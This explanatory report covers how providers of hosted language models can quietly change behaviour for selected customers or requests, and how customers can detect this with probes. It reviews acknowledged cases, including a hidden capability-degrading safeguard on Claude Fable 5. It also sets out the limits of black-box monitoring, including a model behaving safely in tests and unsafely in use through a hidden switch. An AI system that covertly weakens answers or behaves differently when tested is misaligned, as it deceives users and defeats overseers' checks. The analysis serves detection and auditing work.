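# Targeted changes to hosted language models and how customers can detect them

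## What a customer of a hosted model can see

A hosted language model runs on someone else's servers. Customers reach it through an endpoint (a named address plus a model label), send it text and pay for the text that comes back. The organisation that runs the model, called the provider, can change the model's behaviour at any time without customers having to install or approve anything. Many changes affect every customer, but a provider can also change the behaviour for only one customer or one kind of request.

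Suppose a law firm sends contracts to a hosted model and asks it to list the clauses that could cost its client money. For months the lists are nearly complete. Then the model starts to miss more clauses, but only in this firm's requests. The replies still arrive on time, read well and carry the same model label. If the firm watches only this provider, any check it tries has to rely on the little it can see.

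### The path of one request

The firm's own software builds each request from the instructions, the contract and perhaps some passages retrieved from older contracts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, lists this step as one source of variation. If retrieval returns different passages, the firm has sent a different request. The firm should store the exact text of every request so that it can rule out this cause before suspecting anyone else.

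The firm may reach the provider through a reseller or a gateway, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. This intermediary could swap the model, add instructions or return a stored answer to a similar question, and the firm would still receive a reply in the usual format. TrueFoundry's *Chat Completions*, the documentation for one such gateway, describes a reply format with fields for a model label, token counts and a backend fingerprint, but nothing in the format shows who filled them in. Different services can also use the same model names. According to AWS's *Available models*, one of Amazon's cloud services uses exactly the same names for Claude models as their developer, Anthropic, uses on its own service.

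Each request to the provider includes a key that identifies the customer's account, and it can also include other identifiers. Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message* lists optional headers that identify the customer's workspace and the outside party for whom the customer is acting. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its request formats, describes a field for a stable code that identifies the individual end user, which helps OpenAI detect misuse. These identifiers have ordinary purposes, but they would also let the provider treat one account differently from another as it handles each request.

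Next, the request often goes through an input filter, which can let it through, refuse it or send it to a different model. Each OpenAI reply includes a stop reason, which is "content_filter" if OpenAI's filters caused content to be left out. But the customer learns only what the provider reports, so a filter could send certain contracts to a weaker model without changing the usual stop reason.

Routing decides which server, and which copy of the model, handles a request. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider might substitute another model at this point because a smaller one costs less to run, or because a less loaded variant can take the overflow in busy hours. The customer might notice a shorter wait, or nothing. Some routing is disclosed. For example, OpenAI can return the service tier that handled a request, which may differ from the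 tier the customer asked for.

The provider can also place its own instructions ahead of the customer's. One line asking for brief answers would be enough to shorten a contract review. Token counts offer weak evidence of such additions. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write and providers usually bill.) In OpenAI's worked example, the message "Hello!" counts as nine input tokens, although the same text takes up two tokens in the reply. The other seven are presumably hidden text added around the message. A customer could watch for a sudden jump in the input count, but the provider supplies that figure. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Token counting* describes the counts from the company's counting tool as estimates that may include tokens the company adds automatically and does not bill, so an added instruction might not show up on the invoice.

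The model then runs, and its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, determine how it turns a contract into a list of clauses. A provider could load different weights, or the same weights stored less precisely to save space (quantization), and the firm would see only the resulting text. Finally, an output filter may inspect that text and can block, cut or replace it.

### What comes back

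The firm receives the text, a model label, token counts and a few status fields. The provider writes the label into the reply, and the firm has no way to check that it matches the model that produced the text. The firm does not receive the weights, the provider's added instructions or the rules for filtering and routing. It also does not see what other customers got for the same question, which it would most like to know. OpenAI's format still has a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the endpoint that lets customers tell when it has changed, but as of October 2026 OpenAI marks that field as deprecated.

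Some providers also return log-probabilities, which are much more informative than text. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one token. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so zero means certainty and lower values mean less likely tokens. In one of OpenAI's examples, the reply begins with "Hello", which has a log-probability of −0.317 (about 73 percent), and the next most likely token is "Hi", at −1.319 (about 27 percent). The text shows a customer only that the software picked "Hello", while the log-probabilities also show how much more likely it was than "Hi". They can therefore reveal a small change in the model that doesn't alter the wording.

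Not every customer can see token probabilities. OpenAI returns them for at most 20 candidate tokens per position, and support for its request options varies by model. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues reported that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, Together.ai for only one, and Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock for none. Those findings are now old, but providers have a motive to withhold such data. After researchers showed that they could reconstruct a model's full set of token scores through a feature that let customers adjust those scores, several large providers removed or restricted the feature.

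### Fixed names and moving names

A dated model label, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, refers to one snapshot, a frozen version of the model. An alias is a label that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" follows the newest model in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias moved on 6 August 2026 and recommends a different model for production use. According to the 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and also advised customers to name a specific version in production. A firm that used an alias for its contract reviews could get a different model without changing its code.

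A customer can't tell from the format of a model name whether it is pinned to one snapshot or can move to another. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, but a dateless name like claude-sonnet-4-6 still refers to a pinned snapshot. Anthropic describes the belief that such names move as a common misconception.

Much of the service can still change after a customer pins the snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that models with the same snapshot date are "identical across all platforms and do not change", but that commitment covers only the model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) list other things that can alter an endpoint's behaviour: the software that runs the model, caching, routing, hardware, sampling settings and system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). In December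 2025 their monitoring system flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Why the same request gets different answers

The firm can send the same contract twice, a minute apart, and get two different lists even though the provider has changed nothing. The best-known reason is sampling, in which the serving software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, as it normally does. A setting called temperature controls how much weight the less likely tokens get. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the weights, the full input, the sampling procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment makes a run repeatable. A customer of a hosted model controls only some of these.

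Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, the same prompt can produce different completions. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the arithmetic routines with ones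 whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Rounding errors this small matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91, while another run on the same question assigned "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64. After such a flip, the two answers diverge. The team ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For a small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across those combinations, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. A non-reasoning model of similar size varied by less than 2 points. Customers should therefore expect more noise from a model that reasons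 at length before it answers.

The two groups disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how the processor schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and argues that it misses the main cause, because the processor gives identical results when the whole batch is the same. Its demonstration is hard to dispute. Since batch size depends on load, the firm's answers can vary with other customers' traffic, and perhaps with the time of day.

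A provider could remove this variation, but replies would be slower. In the lab's speed test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 with the improved batch-independent version. Even with that version, results still differ between types of processor, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model will therefore probably answer more consistently when asked whether a contract names a governing law than when asked whether a clause is unusual.

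### Kinds of drift

Cai and colleagues write the customer's question as a comparison of two probabilities. P_spec(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the promised model gives answer *y* to request *x*, and P_actual(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the endpoint gives that answer. The provider is honest if the two are equal for every request the customer would send. Their notation doesn't include who is asking. Adding the account *a*, to give P_actual(*y* | *x*, *a*), makes it easier to describe what might have happened to the law firm.

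General drift affects every account and every kind of request, while targeted drift affects only some, which are selected by a trigger rule. If the rule depends on content, the same contract gets the worse answer no matter who sends it, so the firm would gain nothing by opening a second account. If the rule depends on the account, the same contract gets a good answer for one sender and a poor one for another. A rule can also combine the two, for example by affecting one customer's requests only when they concern mergers.

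Either kind of drift can be deliberate or accidental. A provider might restrict risky requests on purpose, as Anthropic did with the safeguard described in the next section for its model Claude Fable 5. Or a routing error might send one group of customers to a faulty server. The firm's missing clauses would look the same in both cases, so they would not show whether the provider intended the change.

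### Telling a change from ordinary variation

A hosted model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so one odd reply doesn't prove that it has. To detect a change, a customer needs a test with known error rates and a reference to compare the endpoint against. The reference could be the customer's own past results, the same model on another host, or a copy on the customer's own machines.

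Suppose the firm asks the model whether each of 100 old contracts contains a penalty clause and marks the replies against its lawyers' answers. The model previously got 10 percent of such contracts wrong, so the firm uses that rate as its reference and sets an alarm at 16 or more errors. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, chance alone produces 16 or more about 4 percent of the time. This is the test's false-alarm rate, and running the test daily would produce about 15 false alarms a year. The test's power is how often it catches a real change of a given size. It catches a rise in the true error rate to 20 percent 87 percent of the time, but a rise to 15 percent only 43 percent of the time. With more contracts, the firm could lower the false-alarm rate and increase the power, but it would have to send more requests and mark more replies.

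These figures assume that the change affects all 100 contracts alike, but a targeted change may affect only a few. If five of the 100 contracts are with one particular client, and the model now gets half of that client's contracts wrong, the same test raises the alarm only 13 percent of the time. A later section covers this and other limits of such probes.

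## Selective and unannounced changes that providers have acknowledged

Providers have admitted to several changes that affected only some requests. Anthropic put the rule for one of them in writing on the day it took effect, 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model. A few trusted partners got the same weights, with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable's extra restrictions rely on classifiers, programs that check requests for certain subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, lists four such subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the acceleration of frontier AI development.

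For the first three subjects, Anthropic passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Requests about frontier development stayed with Fable, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since removed from the card. Its examples of frontier development were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds text to a new model in training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. According to the passage, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

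### Three ways to weaken an answer

The passage listed three methods after "such as", so Anthropic may have used others. It didn't specify which method applied to which request.

Prompt modification changes the customer's request before it reaches the model. A provider could add its own instructions or remove technical details from the question. The customer's records would still show the original request.

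A steering vector acts inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list layer by layer. Researchers can record the activations for two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert answers and superficial ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of differences, *v*, that points from one kind of behaviour towards the other. The serving software can then add a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at a chosen layer:

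*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the effect, and when α is zero, the model behaves as usual. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the software can apply the addition to some requests and not others.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights alone. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, a grid of weights *W* gets an addition made by multiplying two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*:

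*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, training sets only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. A provider can therefore keep one copy of the large model in memory and apply the small addition only to flagged requests. If the provider trained the addition on mediocre answers, the model would probably give mediocre answers in its usual style.

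A provider can use any of these methods without changing the model's label. An engineer who asked for help with a training pipeline could get a plausible answer that was worse than the one Fable would otherwise have given.

Anthropic did deploy the hidden safeguard. Anthropic (2026) explains in the revised card that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that the company has since replaced it. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic tracked because they looked like distress in the model. The launched version did not raise Anthropic's measures of apparent distress. Customers might have noticed failures as obvious as the prototypes', but the launched version presumably ran more smoothly.

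### How many requests it affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Outsiders could not check either figure. The share could have been much higher for an affected customer. If 0.1 percent of organisations sent all the flagged requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30 percent of their traffic. Companies that build AI models probably send far more than the average customer, so the real share was probably lower. A later section calculates how rarely a random test question would have triggered the safeguard.

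Even a much more common substitution can be hard to see in an average score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Fable's visible safeguards sent 20.9 percent of attempts to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports average scores of 84.3 percent for Fable and 88 percent for Mythos 5, which made 445 attempts. If Fable made as many and the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

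### How the hidden rule came to light

Customers learned of the rule by reading about it. In *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion thread from launch day, a reader quoted the card's passage on the rule 52 minutes after the thread opened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry to page 13 of the card, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces it to a paragraph in the 319-page document. The launch announcement had listed only the visible safeguards, so customers who read only the announcement would have missed the hidden one.

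Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers found Fable quietly sending some requests to a lesser model, which the documentation didn't disclose. But the text of 9 June disclosed the restriction and said that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Gizmodo, quoting the same text, calls Anthropic "upfront" about what it was trying to do. Engadget describes no test or measurement, so the evidence strongly suggests that readers learned of the rule from the card rather than from observing Fable's behaviour.

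Users could still have noticed weak answers in the hours before they heard about the rule. But to link those answers to a hidden safeguard, they would have needed to know how well Fable answered the same questions without it, and the public had no access to Mythos 5.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In the card, Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the risk of helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some people to ignore them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained why it had kept the restriction secret.

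According to that statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic has to make it robust, and that takes time. Someone who gets a notice every time the classifier flags a request can keep rewording the request until the notice stops. With a hidden safeguard, they would have to judge after each attempt whether the answer was worse than it should have been, which is slow and uncertain. Anthropic also said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which allowed it to launch quickly with "very few false positives", meaning harmless requests flagged by mistake. Presumably the hidden safeguard didn't have to flag as many related requests to catch reworded ones.

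Some evidence supports this argument. When Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, had already called Fable's launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". But each false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. A user who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may build on it instead of complaining or taking the question to another model. Anthropic would also have lost the complaints that help it find its classifier's mistakes.

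Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, said he was appalled to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the effect on researchers who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

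Anthropic would presumably reply to Neyshabur that it had aimed the classifier at a narrow set of tasks. The revised card says that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Researchers can test that claim on their own work when the safeguard is visible. They couldn't tell whether the hidden version had flagged them, so even researchers it never flagged had reason to distrust a disappointing answer.

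The Fable safeguard changed the model's behaviour after training, while it was answering requests. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* therefore argues that companies should take guarantees about that stage as seriously as the documents they publish about how they train their models to behave. This seems right, because a customer who had studied Anthropic's published goals for Claude, and even tested the model's weights, would still not have known what happened to a flagged request.

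### The change to a visible fallback

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, marks the original passage as undone within 48 hours. Soon afterwards, Anthropic suspended Fable for all customers because of a US government order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The order was reportedly issued because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The hidden version therefore ran so briefly that customers had little chance to measure it.

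Under the new rule, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Software that uses Anthropic's main developer interface gets a refusal by default, with a category indicating the reason. Developers can also choose to have Anthropic send flagged requests to another model automatically, and the response then records the switch. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy. He also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, but the company kept it.

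The card's changelog for 11 June lists the edits. Anthropic replaced the description of the safeguard, deleted a footnote about how the earlier version affected the model's alignment, and kept a passage about the model's welfare that refers to the earlier version. Someone who reads only the revised card can learn that Anthropic once altered Fable's capabilities at runtime on certain requests, but they would need a copy of the original to find the three methods or the traffic estimates. Customers who rely on a provider's documents should save dated copies.

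### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Ten months before Fable, Anthropic accidentally degraded some customers' answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the company's models.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming feature, support for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first, the error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

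The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. As a result, the accident affected some users much more than others, and for those worst affected it amounted to targeted drift.

From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

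The remaining fault was harder to spot. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. The method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

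Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. The routing error peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither service. A customer who sent the same requests to Anthropic and to Bedrock in late August might have seen a difference, though Anthropic doesn't mention anyone who did this.

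Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. By 9 September the company had acknowledged two of the bugs in an incident notice. It denied that it ever degrades quality on purpose "as a result of demand or other factors" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published a full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first error.

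Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the faults, but it doesn't describe any controlled test by a customer. The scale of the problem probably mattered too. If the routing error had stayed at 0.8 percent, the complaints might have remained hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Some changes affect only the customers of one product, even when the underlying model stays the same. Between March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that made Claude Code and two related products worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that its API, which customers' own software uses to send requests, was unaffected.

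On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, so it knew it was giving up some quality for speed. It restored the higher default on 7 April. Goldman describes the spring changes as rolled out "quietly", but Anthropic says it explained this one in a dialog inside the product. Its post mentions no such notice for the other two changes.

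The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model continued the task with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd decisions until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

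On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction that limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. In one test, the instruction lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

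InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's staff couldn't reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the 26 March bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions. In its post, the company thanks users who sent feedback or "posted specific, reproducible examples online" for enabling it to find and fix the problems. Those examples are closer to customer measurements than anything in the Fable case.

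Regular tests sent through the API would not have detected the problem. Suppose the law firm's programmers used Claude Code while its monitoring software sent test questions directly to the same model. The programmers would have had worse results, but the monitoring software would have detected nothing wrong. To detect such a problem, a customer has to test the product it uses, with the same settings and similarly long sessions.

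Anthropic is also defending a consolidated class action over the changes, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, in a federal court in California, according to *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control* (Panin, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic wrongfully degraded its paid Pro and Max plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026, a period that ends more than two weeks after the last fix. Panin, whose company builds AI hardware, writes that Anthropic "intentionally degraded" the product through all three changes. Anthropic's post only partly supports that description. Anthropic made the first and third changes on purpose, but says it expected no loss of quality from the third, and a bug caused the damage from the second. Panin reports no finding by the court.

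### ChatGPT's switching of sensitive messages

In September 2025, OpenAI began switching models in ChatGPT based on what users wrote. It had announced in a 2 September post, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a system that chose a model separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. OpenAI intended the change as a protection and had disclosed it in general terms, but many users had evidently missed the announcement. They noticed the switch from the replies, which was easier because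 they knew GPT-4o's style well and the new model wrote differently. A substitute that imitated the old style would have been much harder to notice.

### What the known cases leave out

These cases became public because a provider disclosed a rule or because many users complained. An undisclosed change that affected only one law firm would probably not become public in either way, so the acknowledged cases can't show how common unacknowledged ones are.

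| Case | Requests affected | Deliberate? | How it came to light | Did customers' own checks reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Frontier AI development; an estimated 0.03% of traffic | Yes | Readers found the rule in the system card | No documented test |
| Anthropic routing error, August–September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | No | Complaints, then Anthropic's investigation | Users noticed worse answers; no controlled test reported |
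| Anthropic corrupted output, August–September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No | Complaints, then Anthropic's investigation | Some replies contained obvious errors |
| Anthropic token-selection bug, August–September 2025 | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | No | Anthropic observed it in Haiku 3.5 | Complaints pointed to Opus 3 |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March–April 2026 | Sessions on the default setting | Yes | Notice in the product | Users noticed weaker results |
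| Claude Code lost reasoning, March–April 2026 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour | No | Complaints, then Anthropic's investigation | Users' reproducible examples helped |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Claude Code sessions with three models | Yes, but Anthropic expected no loss of quality | Complaints, then Anthropic's wider tests | Users complained; Anthropic measured the drop |
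| ChatGPT model switching, September 2025 | Messages on sensitive or emotional subjects | Yes | General announcement, then complaints | Users noticed a different style |

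## Why monitoring one provider can miss a targeted change

A law firm can run its own monitor instead of waiting for a disclosure or a wave of complaints. Each day it sends the provider a batch of probes, requests made only to check the model, and compares the answers with earlier ones. Any probe could reveal general drift, because general drift affects every request. Targeted drift affects only the probes that meet the provider's trigger rule, which the firm doesn't know.

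### The trigger rule in symbols

Let *M* be the model that customers normally get and *M*′ the changed version, which could be a smaller model or the same one with a hidden instruction. The trigger rule *s*(*x*, *a*) equals 1 if the change applies to request *x* from account *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the firm receives answer *y* is then:

P_actual(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P_M(*y* | *x*) if *s*(*x*, *a*) = 0

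P_actual(*y* | *x*, *a*) = P_M′(*y* | *x*) if *s*(*x*, *a*) = 1

A provider might also choose the model partly at random. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that sends request *x* to the other model with a probability *q*(*x*) between 0 and 1, which can depend on the customer's earlier requests as well as the current one.

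*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses almost the same mathematical model to study a different risk, that an AI system might behave safely in tests and unsafely in use. In that paper, the switch is a hidden variable inside the AI system, and the outputs match those of a safe system unless the switch is on. The mathematics is the same if the switch is in the provider's routing software, so the paper's results also apply to the law firm.

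### When no probe meets the rule

Suppose the rule covers only merger agreements from this firm, and all the firm's probes are leases. *M* then answers every probe, exactly as it would if the provider had changed nothing. The answers vary from day to day, but the change doesn't affect how they vary.

Any test the firm runs turns the collected answers into either an alarm or no alarm. The answers have the same probability distribution whether or not the provider has made the targeted change, so the chance of an alarm is the same too. That chance is the test's false-alarm rate when nothing has changed and its power when something has, so the power can't exceed the false-alarm rate. The test described earlier, which raises the alarm at 16 errors in 100 contracts, would go off on about 4 percent of days whether or not the provider was weakening the firm's merger reviews. Testing a million leases,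 using log-probabilities or choosing a better statistic wouldn't raise the power above the false-alarm rate.

The firm learns nothing about the change by choosing each probe based on earlier answers if none of the probes it might choose meets the rule. The first answer has the same distribution with and without the change, so the choice of the second probe does too, and so on through the series.

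This argument assumes that the change affects nothing else the firm measures, which may not be strictly true. If the provider moved merger agreements to separate servers, the leases might come back slightly faster, or they might be batched with fewer other requests, which could change an occasional word in the output. The firm would have trouble telling these effects from those of ordinary changes in load.

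The argument also assumes that the firm learns only from its probes. But the rule does apply to the firm's real merger agreements, so if its lawyers grade a random sample of that work, they can find the change that the lease probes couldn't reveal. The firm could also learn about the rule from a document or another customer, as Fable 5's users did.

### When some probes meet the rule

Imagine two copies of the provider's service, one with the change and one without, that make the same random choices whenever they sample a token. If the firm sends both copies the same probes, it gets the same answers from both until a probe meets the rule. An alarm can therefore go off for one copy and not the other only if at least one probe has met the rule. This limits the power of any test:

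power ≤ false-alarm rate + probability of at least one hit

A test with a 4 percent false-alarm rate and a 10 percent chance of a hit has at most 14 percent power.

Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately a firm can estimate the damage from a change. Let ε be the share of probes that meet the rule, δ the share of real requests that meet it, *L* the difference in error rate between affected and unaffected requests, and *m* the number of probes. In the worst case, the average error of any estimate is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*. Suppose the rule covers 30 percent of the firm's real work but only 0.03 percent of its probes, and the model gets 50 percent of affected contracts wrong instead of 10 percent. The change then adds 12 percentage points to the firm's overall error rate. After 1,000 probes, the firm's estimate could be off by 2.2 points or more on average, however well it analyses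 the answers.

Srivastava also shows that adaptive probing helps little against a rule that selects requests effectively at random, because every new request has the same small chance of triggering it. But the known rules and faults followed a subject, a product setting or a group of servers, so a customer who guesses the pattern can do much better than chance.

### How many probes it takes

Let *f* be the affected share of the traffic from which the firm draws its probes. If it draws *n* probes independently, the chance that at least one meets the rule is

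1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

For a 95 percent chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *f*.

| Affected share *f* | Probes for a 50% chance of a hit | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.03% | 2,311 | 9,985 | 15,349 |

The lowest share in the table is Anthropic's estimate of the traffic Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect, which thezvi quotes from the original system card. Someone sending 100 probes a day, drawn at random from all of Fable's traffic, would have needed 100 days for a 95 percent chance of triggering the safeguard. Anthropic announced after one day that it was withdrawing the safeguard.

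A customer can sample only its own traffic, though, so the relevant share is the proportion of that traffic affected by the change. For the organisations that the safeguard affected, the earlier estimate was about 30 percent if they sent average volumes, and nine probes drawn from their own work would have been enough. If they sent ten times the average, the share falls to 3 percent and the number of probes rises to 99. Even then, they would have needed roughly a hundredth as many probes as someone sampling all of Fable's traffic.

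A firm's choice of probes can also make *f* zero. General-knowledge questions from a public test would never trigger a rule about merger agreements, even if that rule covered half of the firm's work. The value of *f* is also zero if the firm sends its probes from a separate monitoring account and the rule is tied to its main account.

The formula also requires independent draws, but many monitors repeat a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the firm sends the same 100 leases every day for a year, making 36,500 requests. If none of those leases met a fixed rule on the first day, none will meet it on any later day. Repetition helps only when the provider's choice is partly random, as in Zhu and colleagues' version.

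### A hit is not yet a detection

A probe that meets the rule gets an answer from *M*′, but that answer may look ordinary. Let *d* be the chance that an affected answer reveals the change. The chance of catching the change at least once is then 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and the auditor's check catches only 1 percent of the affected answers. The auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of catching the provider, although 29 would give the same chance of receiving at least one affected answer. With the same check and an affected share of 0.03 percent, the auditor would need about a million requests.

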